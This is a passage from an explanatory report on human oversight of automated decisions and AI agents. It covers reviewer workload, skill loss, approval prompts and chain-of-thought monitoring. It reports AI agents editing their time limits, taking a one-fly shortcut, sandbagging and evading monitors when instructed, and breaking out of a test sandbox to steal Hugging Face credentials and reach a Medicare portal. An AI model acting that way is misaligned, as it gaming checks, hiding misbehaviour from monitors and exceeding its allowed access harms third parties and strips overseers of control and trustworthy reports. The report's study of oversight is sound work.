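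*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result about information. In its model, an AI becomes good enough to help a person at one threshold of capability and good enough to replace them at another. The pair outperforms either alone only between these thresholds. The more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the closer the thresholds are, until the pair has no advantage at any level of capability.

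### When advice displaces what the overseer knows

An overseer may have independent information and still use it poorly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. In the November 2025 revision, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not on average.

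The radiologists made two errors, according to *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*: they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information. To see why the second error matters, suppose that a patient has a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia, and that a shadow on the X-ray is five times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The radiologist and the AI both notice the shadow. Because it is the same shadow, it should be counted once, which raises the chance of pneumonia to 36 per cent. A radiologist who treated the AI's finding as independent evidence would count it twice and arrive at 74 per cent.

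*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, found that advice can lead people to use less independent information. Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared their answers with a benchmark based on full information. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When the radiologists saw both the history and the AI predictions, their answers moved furthest from the benchmark in those same cases.

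Some loss is reasonable, because the history has less to add if the AI makes the reading of an image more precise. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much of its value as this could justify. The radiologists worked as actively as before but paid less attention to the history, and their answers stayed closer to the AI's. This happened in all but the most skilled groups.

This finding changes the lesson of the earlier experiments, because giving overseers facts that the model lacks is not enough if the model's answer appears beside those facts and distracts from them. Sterz and colleagues discuss withholding the AI's answer until the radiologist has formed a view, which might help here but would add some time to every case.

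A large field trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), had a more encouraging result. Teams of about five child-protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly selected portion of 4,681 cases, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score, and consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

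Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before. The score was based on records the workers could already read, so it gave them no new facts. Notes from their discussions suggest that, with the family's history summed up in a number, they paid more attention to things the number left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently.

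So advice drew the radiologists away from independent information but seems to have directed the child-protection teams towards it. One likely reason is that the teams knew what information the score used and therefore what it left out. They also discussed each case aloud, and the score predicted something different from what they had to decide. A prediction of foster care does not settle whether a visit this week would help, while a prediction of pneumonia can look like a final diagnosis. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

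The comparison with full automation is less certain than the trial's main result, because Grimon and Mills could not legally let the algorithm decide alone and had to estimate how it would have performed. They conclude that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done without them.

Designers can try to direct an overseer's attention through explanations. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes explanations that highlight the features that give a model information people lack. These could help people like the participants in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), who failed to use signals that the AI exploited well. But such explanations mainly give people reasons to accept advice. An overseer looking for errors needs to be reminded of what the model could not observe.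 *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) presents prompts for this purpose. It cites field studies in which teachers reinterpreted an AI's recommendation, or judged it irrelevant, after considering what else they knew about the classroom.

### Extra facts and needless overrides

People with extra information can also override outputs that were right. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, although they could see defendants and hear arguments that were not part of its input. A fact may be true, vivid and missing from the system's data but still be a poor sign of an error. As with any flag, its value depends on how often it also accompanies correct decisions, which the overseer cannot tell from the fact itself.

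In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the question of how well doctors who are right 80 per cent of the time could tell when an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time has made a mistake. If the diagnosis is a yes or no and their errors are unrelated, then among 100 patients the doctor and the AI will both be right about 72 and both wrong about 2. They will disagree about the other 26, and the AI will be right in 18 of those cases. A doctor who overrides the AI at every disagreement therefore lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent.

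The doctor can do much better by treating a disagreement as a reason to get more evidence. If a separate test that is right 95 per cent of the time settles the 26 disputed cases, overall accuracy rises to almost 97 per cent. The gain is smaller when the doctor and the AI tend to misread the same images. If they are both wrong about 8 patients instead of 2, they disagree about only 14, and the same test brings accuracy to just over 91 per cent, because the 8 patients they both get wrong are never tested.

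## Time, workload and fading skill

A further test can settle a disagreement between a doctor and an AI's output only if someone has time to order it and read the result. An overseer also needs time to read everything else on the screen, and skill to interpret it.

### How many cases a reviewer can judge

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and a proper review of each takes 10 minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Three reviewers have 24 hours a day between them, which allows about 86 seconds per case if nobody takes a break. That time includes opening the file and recording the decision.

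If the three reviewers spend 10 minutes on each case, they finish 144 reviews a day and the backlog grows by 856. They will probably speed up instead. Their employer won't notice unless the software records how long each review took, because an approval after ten seconds looks the same in the file as one after ten minutes.

Having enough staff for the average workload doesn't solve the problem either, because cases arrive unevenly. In a simple model from queueing theory, cases reach a single reviewer at random, and review times vary around an average of S. If the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

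S·ρ / (1 − ρ)

If S, the average review time, is 10 minutes, the wait is 40 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80 per cent of the time and more than three hours for one who is busy 95 per cent of the time. Overseers who must act quickly therefore need a lot of idle time, which can look like waste in a staffing budget.

The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts from AI agents and to lists of bombing targets, such as the thousand or more that US forces hit on the first day of their strikes on Iran.

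### Twenty seconds for a target

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, describes an Israeli military system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. One source, quoted by Longreads (2024), said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

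In twenty seconds, an officer could read about 80 words, enough to take in a name, an age and a short summary, and notice that the person was a woman. That would point to a mistake, because officers assumed that the armed groups had no female fighters. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives two other examples of reported errors: a man with the same name as a Hamas member, and someone who had inherited a phone number. To catch the second, an officer would have to find out when the number changed hands and who was using it now, because the summary would look the same whether or not it had a new user.

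The reported error rate was 10 per cent, so about 100 of every 1,000 people marked were not militants. If 10 of those 100 were women, the check would remove them and leave 90 errors among 990 names, or 9.1 per cent. The check almost never rejects a correct target, but it misses nearly all the wrong ones. The override threshold implies that an officer who knows only the 10 per cent error rate should refuse every target if killing a wrongly identified person is more than nine times as bad as leaving a real militant alone. This calculation leaves out the harm to other people in the building, which counts against a strike even when the identification is right.

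The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it says the computer's output is only advisory and people still make the key decisions. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, the military described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that the database was a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

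The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. But the 20-second claim is hard to verify. It comes from an investigation based on six unnamed intelligence sources, and The Conversation points out that the Guardian's report relied on the same people, so it isn't independent confirmation. Records of how long officers spent on each target and what they opened would help settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

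### Recovering when automation fails

Extra time is of limited use to an overseer who has lost track of the work or forgotten how to do it. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task that an expert system automated to different degrees. When the system failed, people who had worked with more automation took longer to decide what to do and had lower situation awareness. They had perceived the data about as well as people working by hand, but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

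*Humanwashing* (2026) points out that the "loop" in Endsley and Kiris's out-of-the-loop problem is mainly an information loop, which keeps a person aware of the situation, rather than a control loop. An overseer with a working veto may therefore have control and still be out of the loop in this sense.

A person who takes over the controls needs time to regain awareness. Drivers who take over from an automated car can need another 15 to 25 seconds before they drive normally. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels 400 to 700 metres in that time.

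In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested 30 people and found that they recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that order matched the order of people's results. Tau runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (0.51), but with worse performance when people had to take over after it failed (−0.34) and with lower situation awareness (−0.29). They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

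The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the figures were 0.68 for normal work and −0.90 for taking over. This suggests overseers should keep making some of the choices themselves. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured how well people took over, so the −0.90 is weak evidence.

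Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead tested licensed operating crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the wrong thing failed in this experiment, because a valve in the plant stuck while the software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working. They also object that the situation awareness test asked which readings were important rather than what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. But Wickens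 and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard the question as open.

The objection about the valve matters for overrides because an overseer has to override guidance software when the software itself is wrong, and the simulator experiment did not test that. Software that works may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, as it would have at Three Mile Island.

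### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. In examinations done without the software, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) in the three months before its introduction to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its size is uncertain.

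The study had no comparison group of centres without the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. Workload is one candidate, since busier endoscopists may look less carefully. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, 734 of them with the software, up from 795 in the earlier period. Even with the software, the detection rate was only 25.3 per cent, lower than the rate without it three months earlier. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the aided rate should probably have been higher. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

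A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

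| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they used the software was statistically significant. Three experienced endoscopists did better after the software was removed than before, and three did worse.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish endoscopists were switching between aided and unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using the software, so any loss of skill may have been temporary. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software and may not have come to depend on it. The trial also has weaknesses, since three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the others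 may have improved through practice over about two years.

Other studies offer some evidence against a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those who trained with the software later did better on quality measures. In both studies, the software's effect is hard to separate from ordinary learning.

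The Polish arrangement is closer to an overseer's position, because an overseer who relies on a system every day has to manage without it the moment it fails. Skill that might return after a few months would come too late to help. Neither trial measured the most relevant outcome, which is how often endoscopists using the software find growths that it misses.

### What each remedy gives up

Organisations that cannot review every case properly can review fewer cases. To compare the options, suppose again that 20 of the 1,000 daily decisions are errors and that, as before, leaving an error counts as 10 and a needless override as 1. Suppose also that a ten-minute review has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, that an 86-second review has a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and that half of the errors are among the top 144 cases in a risk ranking.

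| Approach | Reviewers | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on every case | 21 | 16 | 49 | 111 |
| 86 seconds on every case | 3 | 6 | 98 | −38 |
| Ten minutes on 144 random cases | 3 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 16 |
| Ten minutes on the 144 riskiest cases | 3 | 8 | 6.7 | 73 |

With these invented but plausible rates, a quick look at every case is worse than no review. Random sampling corrects few errors and leaves the people affected by the rest unprotected, but it gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. After 20 working days, the reviewers have checked 2,880 cases, enough to tell an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 3 per cent. The 10 per cent figure for Lavender reportedly came from a sample that intelligence staff checked by hand.

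Triage by risk corrects more errors with the same staff, and good evidence supports it in breast screening. Sánchez reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned almost 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which software scored each mammogram and only the highest-scoring ones went to two. Reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds did not rise significantly. But a radiologist still read every mammogram. An organisation that lets low-risk cases through unseen loses that check. It can limit the loss by using some of the 144 reviews for a random sample of those cases, though this leaves fewer reviews for risky ones. It can also rank cases by the harm an error would do, but then people with smaller claims get less protection.

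Slower release means letting decisions take effect only as fast as people can review them. Three reviewers could clear a one-off surge of 1,000 cases in a week. If 1,000 arrive every day, the queue keeps growing, and the organisation has to hire more people or automate fewer decisions. Slower release also gives up much of the speed that automation was meant to provide. It suits decisions that are hard to reverse and can wait, such as striking a fixed site on a list drawn up before a war, but not urgent ones, such as whether to intercept an incoming missile. A delay can also do harm, for example to a family waiting for childcare benefits to start. A notice period before benefits stop, however, lets the family keep its money and gives it time to send the document that the system lacked.

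None of this maintains the overseer's skill. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would lack that experience. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, similarly recommends that professionals who use AI also work without it regularly, and compares this to pilots flying without the autopilot. A course about AI is unlikely to replace this practice, since in one trial in Sánchez's review, wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

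Manual practice takes time from review. If the three reviewers decided 50 of the 1,000 cases from scratch and spent 20 minutes on each, they would use almost 17 of their 24 hours. Practice can also harm the people whose cases are used for it. In a colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, detection software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. At those rates, an endoscopist who switched it off for 100 patients would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of them, though the missed adenomas would mostly be small. A radiologist who reads a scan before consulting the tool gets practice without this loss.

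The Polish study also makes it less clear how much practice is enough. Almost half of the examinations after the software arrived were unaided, yet detection in those examinations still fell. Skill may have declined despite this frequent practice, or a heavier workload may have been the cause, in which case more practice would not have helped.

Simulators let people practise safely and can include failures that an operator might otherwise meet once in a career. They are expensive for complex work and, as Bainbridge noted, cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen.

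## Supervising AI agents that act over many steps

Unforeseen faults are a particular problem with AI agents, because an agent decides how to reach a goal. An agent combines a language model with software that lets the model take actions such as running programs, editing files or using websites. A person states a goal, the model plans the steps, and the software carries them out while the model revises the plan based on the results. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh point out that the person hands over both the work and the discretion over how to do it.

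An agent's final output comes after many smaller decisions that it may not show. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About 40 of every 100 runs will then contain at least one wrong step. If half of those runs still end in an answer that looks right, a supervisor who checks only the answers will pass about 80 runs, 20 of which contain a mistake. Many of these mistakes will be harmless, but the supervisor cannot tell which.

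An agent can also do things that its output doesn't mention. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system that ran scientific experiments and wrote up the results. When some experiments exceeded the time limit its users had set, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the results would have had no reason to suspect this.

### One fly in place of a group

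Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose members were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory work. In one task, the agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies.

The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin of error, so the scientists at first believed that it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly "as a proxy for the entire group of flies". That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but the analysis had ignored the differences between flies that made the task scientifically meaningful.

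Repeating a task on new data can expose a shortcut like this without anyone reading the agent's steps. Suppose one fly in five is close enough to the average to pass. The shortcut would then work on one dataset in five, but it would work on all of three different datasets less than 1 per cent of the time. However, the supervisor must already know the right answers to use this check, and in that case seldom needs an agent.

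Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over what it may do, and timely intervention when it fails. Knowledge and observation are roughly what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, while control and intervention belong to causal power. In the agents that Passi and Singh observed, builders usually put intervention ahead of knowledge and observation, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

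People can exercise oversight before, during or after a run, and Passi and Singh call these three practices steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. A user may restrict which files it can open, cap its spending, or explain the method it should follow. The laboratory's members disagreed about how much to explain. The agent has to guess if it gets too little guidance, but giving it enough requires the user to do much of the thinking first.

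Real-time monitoring, or watching for signs of trouble during the run, works best when the supervisor knows what to look for. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to classify the leg movements of walking flies. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so the lead researcher plotted both and checked that one went forward as the other went back. If they had moved together, he would have known within seconds that something was wrong with the data. Like the comparison of flows in a leaking tank, this check relies on a regularity in the world that doesn't depend on the agent. But it would miss a labelling error of a single video frame, because the graph would still look normal.

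Post-hoc auditing means reconstructing events after they happen, which is how the scientists discovered the substitute fly. It comes too late to prevent an irreversible action.

The examples come from one laboratory, so they don't show how often agents take such shortcuts. The scientists had prepared the right answers and made time to study the agents' records. People who use an agent to save time are less likely to do either.

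### Six channels and who produces them

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to remove duplicates from a list of 5,000 customers, and the agent wrongly treats people who share an email address as the same person. The worker could discover the mistake in any of six ways.

| Channel | Who produces it | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model, before acting | The steps it proposes | Changes it makes later |
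| Approval prompt | The software, around a command from the model | One action about to happen | Earlier steps, and actions that need no approval |
| Live activity view | The software, often with text from the model | The current step, and the tools and files in use | Which of the steps matter |
| Log | The software that runs the tools | Actions in the order they happened | Why the agent took them, and effects the software doesn't record |
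| Summary | The model, after acting | The result and a short account of the work | Whatever the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| Written reasoning | The model, while working | Considerations behind an action | Any processing the model doesn't put into words |

The mistake is easiest to catch in the plan. If the plan proposes merging records with the same email address, the worker may remember that couples often share one. But the agent may start matching by email only after another method has failed, so this step won't be in the original plan. The worker might then see an approval prompt for deleting 50 rows that doesn't show whose they are. The live view might show the deletion for a few seconds among dozens of routine steps.

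The log is usually the best record of what the agent did, but it can be long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Even after reading the whole log, a reader often cannot tell why an agent chose a tool or changed its approach.

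A summary takes seconds to read, but the agent wrote it, along with the plan, the reasoning and the command in the approval prompt. If the agent has misunderstood the task, all of these may repeat the error, just as an explanation of a single decision repeats a faulty input. The worker therefore needs evidence from outside the agent to check them against. Suppose the summary reports that 40 duplicates were removed from the customer list. If the list had 5,000 customers before the run and has 4,950 after it, ten deletions need explaining. Both counts should come from the customer database, because a count from the agent could contain the same error as the summary.

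### How people use approval prompts

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of them.

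That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if 999 of every 1,000 were safe. Better evidence comes from a study in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work. Once in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

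The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They may have become tired, or a long run of harmless prompts may have led them to expect the next one to be harmless too. The study followed people through one session, so it cannot show how supervision changes over months of use.

Anthropic's data on settings suggest that users as a group are relying less on approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The data don't track individual users over time, and some users may have replaced approvals with other checks, such as reviewing the finished code.

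People are much more willing to object to a plan than to a technical command, and users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. One likely reason is that a plan describes what the user will get, which is easier for the user to judge. But a rejection may only mean that the user wants something different, so this figure doesn't show that people find more dangers in plans.

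In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on most of its plans for individuals and teams. In this mode, a second automated system checks each action and blocks those it classes as risky. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89 per cent. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands overall. A person clicking through the same prompts after the automated check would therefore have added very little protection.

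An automated check can make human review more useful by reducing the number of cases a person has to review. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, and the check blocks 89 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the safe ones. About 15 per cent of the blocked commands are then dangerous, so a person who sees only these has far more reason to read each one than a person who sees every command. Claude Code does something like this when it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. However, the person never sees the dangerous commands that the check allows.

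Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because auto mode lets customers leave its agents running for longer. It doesn't report the study's false-alarm rates for either the testers or the automated check, so readers can't work out how much useful work each would have stopped. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

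### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is text that a model produces while working towards an action. Unlike a summary, it exists before the action, so a supervisor or a monitoring program may be able to use it in time to intervene. It can also show that an agent considered a limit on what it was allowed to do, which a log of its actions can't. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent that was taking part in an attack on another company's systems. The agent called this "arguably unauthorized".

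Researchers have known for some time that agents' written reasoning might not last as evidence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). The system card, OpenAI's technical account of Astra, defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's written reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). The card calls the decrease "substantial" (reported in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

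OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside text about something else, and thinks the evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

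These results show that Astra can evade monitors when told to, not that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it keeps more closely to its instructions and limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a fall in flags is harder to interpret when monitorability has fallen too. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 tasks and its monitor detects 80 of them. If its successor misbehaves just as often but the monitor detects only 40, the number of flags halves. The more OpenAI's monitors relied on written reasoning, the more this problem could affect its figure.

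Future models may give supervisors less to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of their processing without producing any text. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

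For now, written reasoning is more useful for finding misbehaviour than for ruling it out. A passage that describes breaking a rule gives a supervisor good reason to stop and check, but the absence of such a passage is less reassuring with Astra than it was with Sol. OpenAI has extended monitoring to all uses of Astra that involve tools, but also calls for auditing methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

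### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack software, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test at any time, and several of them had seen signs of trouble in the weeks before. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report.

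| Date | Who | What they could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say; the leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance of the board |
| 27 June | On-call staff | An alert, which they traced to a test whose agents were using a message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
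| 5 July | Incident responders | An outage, and signs that someone had taken control of an internal server | Took the server offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer | Hugging Face's public notice of an intrusion | Asked whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Security staff | A new alert, then stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

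On 27 June the on-call staff had a way to stop the agents and two weeks to do it. They also knew about the message board. In their defence, an alert about suspicious network activity is weak evidence of trouble during a hacking test, because a test that is going well may trigger the same alert. The message board was stronger evidence, since the agents were not supposed to communicate. Stopping the test would also have done little harm compared with an attack on another company. Like the person beside the factory robot, the staff could have stopped first and looked for the cause afterwards.

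The leaders who handled the July outage had the authority to keep the tests suspended, but did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Without that information, the leaders could reasonably treat the outage as a security problem with one server, which they repaired.

Hugging Face, by contrast, could defend its own systems but had no control over the agents. It had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and had already replaced some of the stolen credentials. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. Hugging Face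 had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and the connection became clear when they compared it, a week after the intrusion had ended.

OpenAI already had programs that check agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after the intrusion, when it knew what to look for, and based it on agents that preceded Astra.

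OpenAI has since required its staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff no longer need to understand an incident before acting, which suits work that can safely stop. The burden on staff depends on the number of false alarms. If 20 alerts a day needed 30 minutes each, they would take ten hours of staff time, and people might start dismissing them as quickly as they approve prompts.

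The monitoring tools need protection as well, because a supervisor can trust a log only if the agent cannot change it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though it doesn't report that they tampered with the tool's records.

Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. It asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore doesn't assess the decisions of May and June, when OpenAI had its best chances to prevent the intrusion.

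### An Australian Medicare portal

In the Hugging Face case, somebody at OpenAI saw warning signs before the damage, but OpenAI found an earlier incident only by searching old records. In that incident, on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

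OpenAI could have stopped the agent, but there is no public evidence that anyone there was watching it. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could have cut off the agent's access but did not detect it. The task was innocent, so a supervisor who saw only the request and a finished report on medical spending would have had little reason to ask how the agent got the figures. A log of the sites the agent contacted would have been more useful, if somebody had read it or a program had checked it for access to non-public data.

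OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, almost eight weeks after the access, following a review of billions of agent runs. It told the Australian government four weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's security team saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

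Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the agent's access. By the time OpenAI knew about the access, nobody could override it. But Services Australia could still repair the portal, and every week without a warning left the weakness open to anyone else who found it.

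## Moving knowledge to the authority, or authority to the knowledge

OpenAI knew about the access to the Medicare portal for about four weeks before it told the agency that could fix the weakness. An organisation can close such a gap by informing the person who has the authority to act, or by giving that authority to the person who has the information. Economists and soldiers studied this choice long before there were automated decisions to override.

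### What makes knowledge hard to move

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) makes the classic argument for moving authority to the knowledge, as part of a case against central economic planning. A panel of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but other useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is leaving half empty. Statistics sent to a planner lose some of this knowledge because they lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine what should be done. A planner who learns that the country's ships have 10,000 tonnes of empty space still doesn't know which one could take a cargo on Tuesday. A risk score loses details from a family's file in much the same way.

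Hayek concluded that such decisions belong with the "man on the spot", who still needs some information about the rest of the economy. Prices summarize that information for him. When tin becomes scarce, its users only need to know that it costs more, not whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

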